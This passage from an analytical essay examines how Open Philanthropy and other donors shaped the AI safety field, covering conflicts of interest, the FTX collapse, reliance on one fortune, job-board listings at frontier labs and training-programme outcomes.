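The funders had said openly that they wanted to build a field. In 2017, Dewey wrote that Open Philanthropy hoped there would be large, lively fields of experts criticising one another's work before powerful AI arrived. He wanted to reach existing academics through fellowships and workshops at mainstream conferences, which is nearly the opposite of creating a closed community. But he also described "relationship-based grants", in which staff got to know professors and talked at length about their interests. A funder that works this way may find it hard not to favour people who think as it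 does. Karnofsky worried about an echo chamber affecting his own judgement, and Ahmed and colleagues described how a similar problem could spread through a whole field.

Defenders of the funders can reply that new fields usually begin with a few enthusiasts and a patron, and that universities were doing little of this work when the donors arrived. They can add that explaining how a belief spread does not show that it is false. Both points are fair, but if most of the people who study a danger owe their careers to donors who believe in it, outsiders still have good reason to discount their claims, even true ones.

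In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reviewed mostly peer-reviewed research on AI safety and found much practical work on current systems, such as making them harder to fool and easier to understand. They argued that treating safety as a matter of existential risk excludes researchers who come to it from other directions, misleads the public about what the field does, and leads people who doubt the predictions of extinction to resist safety measures too. This last concern is very close to Karnofsky's fear. They proposed a broad definition of safety that requires no particular view about extinction, so that outsiders could join the field more easily.

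A broad definition would also make safetywashing easier, because almost any improvement in reliability could then count as safety research. Someone who expects AI to escape human control would add that customers already pay for the practical work, so donors should fund the work that customers won't.

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas had made a more modest suggestion in 2021, that people worried about present harms and people worried about distant ones could support the same policies without agreeing on the reasons. Something like that happened in California. Encode Justice began in 2020 by campaigning against a proposal to replace cash bail with algorithmic risk assessments, a typical AI ethics concern. Four years later it co-sponsored SB 1047 with the political arm of the Center for AI Safety.

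## Which harms went unforeseen, and did the funders' precautions work?

In 2016, Karnofsky listed his own echo chamber among his worries, and Ahmed and colleagues later described a similar problem across the field. Several other harms were not on his list: one of the largest donors turned out to be a fraud, much of the field came to depend on a single fortune, and donor-funded programmes trained people who went to work at AI companies.

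Open Philanthropy kept most of the promises it made in 2016 to avoid doing harm. The promises probably reduced the risks it had in mind, such as weak research and anger among scientists. But they mostly covered what the funder said and which research it chose, so they offered little protection against problems with money and jobs.

### Five promises

| Promise in 2016 | Kept? | Could it have caught the later harms? |
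|---|---|---|
| Stay close to leading AI researchers and safety groups | Yes | It helped avoid hostility, but created conflicts of interest |
| Let technical experts judge research | Mostly | It could catch weak research, but not useful research that sped up AI |
| Consult widely before large grants | Apparently | Only if the people consulted raised the right objections |
| Speak about AI carefully, including its benefits | By the funder, yes | No, because grantees spoke for themselves |
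| Fund work that would be useful in many scenarios | Yes | No, because much of it was useful to AI companies too |

Open Philanthropy took expert review seriously. A panel of experts had chosen the winners of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants, and Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy would not have taken part if its own nontechnical staff had chosen them. It was less strict with MIRI, whose grant it increased in 2017 while Open Philanthropy's advisers were still sceptical on balance. But expert review would not have stopped RLHF, because RLHF was good research. Reviewers would have had to ask who else could use the method, and machine learning professors have no special skill at answering that question.

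The funder's consultations are harder to judge. Before the OpenAI grant, it talked to safety groups and other laboratories, but it does not seem to have published their advice, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone objected.

Open Philanthropy's promise about public language covered only its own statements. Its posts discussed the benefits of AI, but the Center for AI Safety, which it funded, published a one-sentence statement comparing the danger to nuclear war. Open Philanthropy could have demanded a say in what its grantees published, but that would have given one donor even more control over the field, which would probably have been worse than a few alarming statements.

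Karnofsky's last precaution was to favor supporting people with strong technical backgrounds. This was sensible, because he did not know when transformative AI would come or what it would look like, and such people could adapt. But people who can adapt to many kinds of safety work can usually learn to build AI too, and AI companies could pay them far more.

### The price of good connections

Karnofsky thought one of the best ways to avoid doing harm was to know as many of the leading researchers and safety groups as possible. He considered Open Philanthropy unusually well placed to do this. Dewey, for example, had worked at two of the main groups concerned with AI risk and been a research associate at a third, MIRI.

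These connections helped Open Philanthropy recognise early that OpenAI would matter, and probably helped it win over academics. But the companies that build the most advanced AI employ many of the people who understand it best, so a funder that relies on those people for advice will make friends at the companies and sometimes hire from the same small group.

The ties that Open Philanthropy disclosed with the OpenAI grant were an early example, and the conflict grew when Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, helped start Anthropic in 2021. Berger (2024) wrote in *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment* that Karnofsky helped run the funder until July 2023. So for about two years, he helped lead a funder that studied the risks of a company his wife had co-founded. He left for Carnegie, a think tank, in April 2024 and later joined Anthropic.

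A funder without such friends would have been less biased but less informed. Open Philanthropy could have kept the advice and reduced the bias by leaving the final decision to people with no ties to the company. That would have been difficult in 2017, when it had a small staff and Karnofsky led it.

### The collapse of FTX

In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation launched the Future Fund to support work on improving humanity's long-term prospects, including work on AI risk. According to EA Forum's *Future Fund*, it planned to give away at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion. Nick Beckstead, who helped run the fund, had written Open Philanthropy's 2015 post about which technologies a funder might regret speeding up.

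The fund had made grants worth about $100 million when FTX, which supplied its money, collapsed that November. Its staff resigned in an open letter, warning that the fund could not honour "many committed grants" (Reynolds 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from customers, and a jury later convicted him of fraud.

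According to a Reuters report summarised by the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023), some researchers at leading universities never received the money they were expecting from the fund. Others tried to return their grants before anyone could order them to.

FTX's bankruptcy managers wanted money back for its creditors. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed 80,000 Hours and several other effective altruist projects, paid them $26,786,503, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. According to *EV updates*, which announced the settlement, all of this money came either from FTX or from donors who knew about the settlement and supported using their gifts to pay it. Some of those donors may therefore have paid for work that Bankman-Fried had taken credit for funding.

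BERI, a charity that helps university researchers working on existential risk, gave back all its FTX money too (*BERI returns all FTX funds*). Smaller recipients had less reason to fear a lawsuit. According to a comment on the court papers in *Habryka's Quick takes*, suing many of the small groups that got FTX money through Effective Ventures would have cost more than it was worth. But recipients could not be sure of this at first. In a discussion of *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, one of them described giving a whole grant to charity once the deadline for claims had passed.

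The Future Fund's promises backfired in the strict sense for some grantees. A group that hired researchers because of a promised grant and then had to dismiss them was worse off than if the fund had never made the promise. Researchers who received small grants and finished their projects may still have been better off.

The scandal also hurt the reputation of effective altruism, and Britain's Charity Commission investigated Effective Ventures, according to Protos' *FTX-funded charity Effective Ventures agrees to return donations*. The charity hired the law firm Mintz, which examined tens of thousands of messages and documents and found no evidence that anyone at the charity had known about the fraud. Effective Ventures did not publish the details, citing confidentiality and legal privilege. It acknowledged that knowledge of a crime was not the only concern. Another is whether its leaders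 should have been more suspicious.

Nobody seems to have measured how much the scandal harmed work on AI risk in particular. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy, and public concern about AI then rose sharply, so the scandal probably had little effect on public opinion. The effect may have been larger in Washington, where opponents could connect anyone funded by effective altruists with a famous fraud.

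None of the 2016 precautions could have prevented this, because they were Open Philanthropy's promises about its own grants. An AI researcher would not have known whether a cryptocurrency exchange was stealing from its customers, and FTX's professional investors had missed the fraud too. But grantees could have protected themselves without detecting it, by waiting for the money to arrive before they hired people and by keeping more of it in reserve.

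### Depending on one fortune

FTX's collapse left work on AI risk more dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna. In 2016 Karnofsky had noticed that no other private donor except Musk seemed to be giving on a similar scale, and he counted this as a reason to enter the field. Open Philanthropy looks for neglected causes because its money can do more there. But a very large donor that enters a neglected field usually becomes its main funder, so the neglect that attracted Open Philanthropy also made the field likely to depend on it.

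A group that relies on one donor has a reason not to annoy it, even if the donor says it welcomes criticism. The donor can also change the field without changing anyone's opinions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that groups whose work appeals to the donor have a 95% chance of keeping their funding each year, and other groups have an 85% chance. After ten years, about 60% of the groups the donor likes will survive, compared with 20% of the others. If the two kinds were equally common at the start, about three-quarters of the survivors will be groups the donor likes, even though each grant decision may have looked reasonable.

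The same problem now arises with money from AI companies. The forum post *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* compares safety groups funded by wealth from Anthropic to an institute that tests a company's drugs with that company's money. Even if the drugs are good and the researchers honest, the institute will find it harder to report that a drug doesn't work. Similarly, a safety group may find it harder to call for limits on Anthropic.

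There could soon be a lot of this money. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. After the company's public offering, their pledges would probably exceed the roughly $4 billion that Coefficient Giving had helped Moskovitz and Tuna give by late 2025. The founders may well spend much of the money on other causes, though. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, has said, "We’re definitely not the Anthropic Foundation."

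The Next Web, which quoted that remark, raised a different objection. If Coefficient's budget rises and falls with the price of AI shares, a crash would leave less money for checking AI systems just when there was more reason to check them. Depending on share prices is a real weakness, because safety groups need steady funding to keep their staff. But it is doubtful that a crash would create more need for checks. AI companies might cut corners after a crash, but a crash might also mean that AI was less powerful than investors had thought, and so needed less safety research.

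### Where the trainees went

80,000 Hours runs a job board for people who want to work on what it considers the world's most pressing problems, and for years it has included jobs at frontier labs. In 2024 a forum user called Raemon argued in *80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from the job board* that OpenAI had been too reckless and manipulative to deserve free help with recruitment. By then, two waves of safety researchers had left OpenAI, and the public had learned that the company had threatened to take back departing employees' shares if they criticised it.

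The job board's manager agreed that OpenAI had been manipulative, and had lost confidence that it would put safety first, but he did not regard a listing as an endorsement. After the news about the shares, 80,000 Hours had limited its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work, dropping jobs with a looser connection to safety. It reworded its disclaimers during the discussion.

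One critic was unimpressed by the timing, because he had emailed the staff with his concerns 14 months earlier and three years had passed since the first group of safety researchers left. He also counted 33 Anthropic jobs still listed on the job board.

Defenders of the listings argued that OpenAI would fill the jobs anyway, so it was better to have people there who cared about safety. Raemon replied that OpenAI was good at hiring competent people and moving them into capabilities work. If it chose one applicant over another, it probably expected that person to be slightly more useful.

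Another commenter had a better argument against the listings. OpenAI was the most famous AI company in the world, so anyone experienced enough to do good safety work there would already know it was hiring. The people who needed a job board to find out were likely to be younger and less able to resist pressure from an employer. If that is right, the listings did little good, but they may not have done much harm either, since OpenAI had no shortage of applicants.

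People argued about this again in 2025, when 80,000 Hours released a popular video about *AI 2027*. In a comment on *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, an academic who works on AI safety complained that three of the first five jobs viewers found through the video were at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He thought that years of such advice had drawn people away from universities who might have become independent critics of the companies or advisers to governments, and that donors had then lost interest in academic work because the exciting research seemed to be happening inside the labs. The job board's manager replied that its policy was not to list capabilities jobs at frontier companies.

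The academic's complaint is more worrying than the claim that the job board sped up AI, because a small field has more trouble replacing its independent experts than a company has replacing one engineer. 80,000 Hours has since become more cautious. Its *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially revised in August 2024) warns that some of these jobs "might also be extremely harmful" and tells readers to be willing to leave. A later page, *What should you do next?*, encourages people at the labs to use their influence. It gives as one example Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI and became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute.

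There is some data on what trainees do afterwards. MATS, a research training programme that Open Philanthropy has funded, surveyed people who had attended its first four rounds. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* gives the answers of the 72 who replied by mid-2024:

| Current work | Share |
|---|---|
| A job or internship in AI alignment or control | 49% |
| Independent alignment research | 29% |
| A job or internship in AI capabilities | 1.4% |
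| Other | About 21% |

The figure for capabilities represents one person. Two more people gave the same answer too late to be counted, and including them would raise the share to 4%. Two of the three were working at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, although one of them also did alignment work. The third was at a programme for safety start-ups.

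More than half of the roughly 157 alumni did not reply, and someone who had left safety for capabilities might prefer not to tell MATS. But even if a fifth of those who didn't reply had moved to capabilities, only about one in eight of all alumni would be working on them. So the survey is decent evidence against the claim that the programme mainly trained people to build more powerful AI.

*Apply to MATS 9.0* reports that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security, with more than 200 at organisations such as Anthropic, OpenAI, METR and Britain's AI Security Institute. These figures don't show how much the alumni who do safety work help the companies. A person who improves RLHF at a lab would count as working on alignment, but might also make the lab's products easier to sell. The total of more than 200 also combines companies with groups that are supposed to check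 them, and a worried donor would most want to see those counted separately.

### Was the echo chamber to blame?

Karnofsky's circle judged the importance of AI risk better than most outsiders did, since AI advanced faster than most people expected. A funder that had given more weight to outside opinion in 2016 would probably have acted too late.

The echo chamber better explains why neither faster AI progress nor the flow of staff to the labs was listed as a harm. Some of Open Philanthropy's main advisers worked at a lab or soon would. They had good reason to think that a careful person could do useful work there, so they were unlikely to warn the funder about people like themselves.

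Asking more people helps less than it seems to if they all share the same assumptions. If *n* advisers are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, their average opinion is only as reliable as that of

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

independent advisers. With a correlation of 0.1, Open Philanthropy's 25 conversations with researchers in 2016 would be worth about seven independent opinions, and with a correlation of 0.5, only two. Its search for sceptics should have lowered the correlation on whether AI was dangerous. But nearly everyone it approached had chosen a career in AI, so they were likely to agree that progress in AI was good.

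However, an echo chamber does not explain everything. Karnofsky had heard that capabilities might outrun safety from Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, who belonged to the same small community. People outside effective altruism also failed to foresee what happened at FTX.

A simpler explanation, which fits more of the omissions, is that Karnofsky did not ask what would happen if the plan succeeded and the field grew large enough to attract dishonest donors and supply companies with staff. His list was mainly about whether the funder's beliefs were right and how other people would react to its message. The question seems obvious in hindsight, but in 2016 he had good reason to worry more that the work would achieve nothing.

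### New rules and a new name

Open Philanthropy became less open about its conflicts of interest soon after the OpenAI grant. According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, it has generally not published its staff's relationships with grantees since August 2017, and it removed most of the old disclosures from its website. Staff still had to report these relationships internally. Open Philanthropy argued that some disclosures had needlessly invaded people's privacy, and that refusing to fund anyone its staff knew would have meant missing some of its best opportunities. Both reasons are fair, but the change made it harder for outsiders to check for the bias Karnofsky had warned about.

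Coefficient Giving's internal rules now look fairly strict. Its *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires people who investigate grants to keep a list of relevant relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and financial interests, and to update it at least once a year. The legal team then recommends how to handle any conflict, which can mean having the person tell the others who approve the grant, bringing in an independent reviewer, or taking the person off the case. Staff may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list. An earlier version, *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)*, was on the funder's website when it was still called Open Philanthropy.

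These rules might have changed the OpenAI grant. The legal team could have asked Karnofsky to step aside because of his ties to the Amodeis, or it could have only required him to disclose them to the other decision-makers. The policy also discourages staff from joining nonprofit boards, especially those of grantees, and suggests that they attend as observers or give detailed feedback instead. A seat on OpenAI's board was much of what Open Philanthropy wanted in return for its $30 million grant in 2017.

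The funder renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explains that it had worked mainly as "outsourced staff" for Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation for most of its history, and now wanted to attract other donors. The word "open" in its old name also fit less well than before. In its early years it published notes from almost every conversation with an expert, and wrote about the possible downsides of new employees, but it found that this "didn’t scale well" as it grew. It hired its first communications director in 2024, eight years after Karnofsky promised to take care over how it talked about AI.

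Coefficient's search for other donors is the change most likely to reduce the field's dependence on one fortune. It turned its programmes into funds that anyone giving more than $250,000 a year can ask to join. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that it had directed over $100 million from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna in 2024, and more than twice as much in 2025. Much of that went to causes such as lead poisoning, so AI safety groups may still depend heavily on Moskovitz and Tuna. Even with more donors, these groups would gain little independence if Coefficient's staff still chose the grants for every donor.

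Effective Ventures did more to distribute power. After the FTX settlement, it announced that 80,000 Hours and its other projects would become separate organisations with their own leaders, and it began to investigate its donors more thoroughly. Coefficient's published conflict-of-interest rules, by contrast, cover its staff but do not mention its donors' investments.
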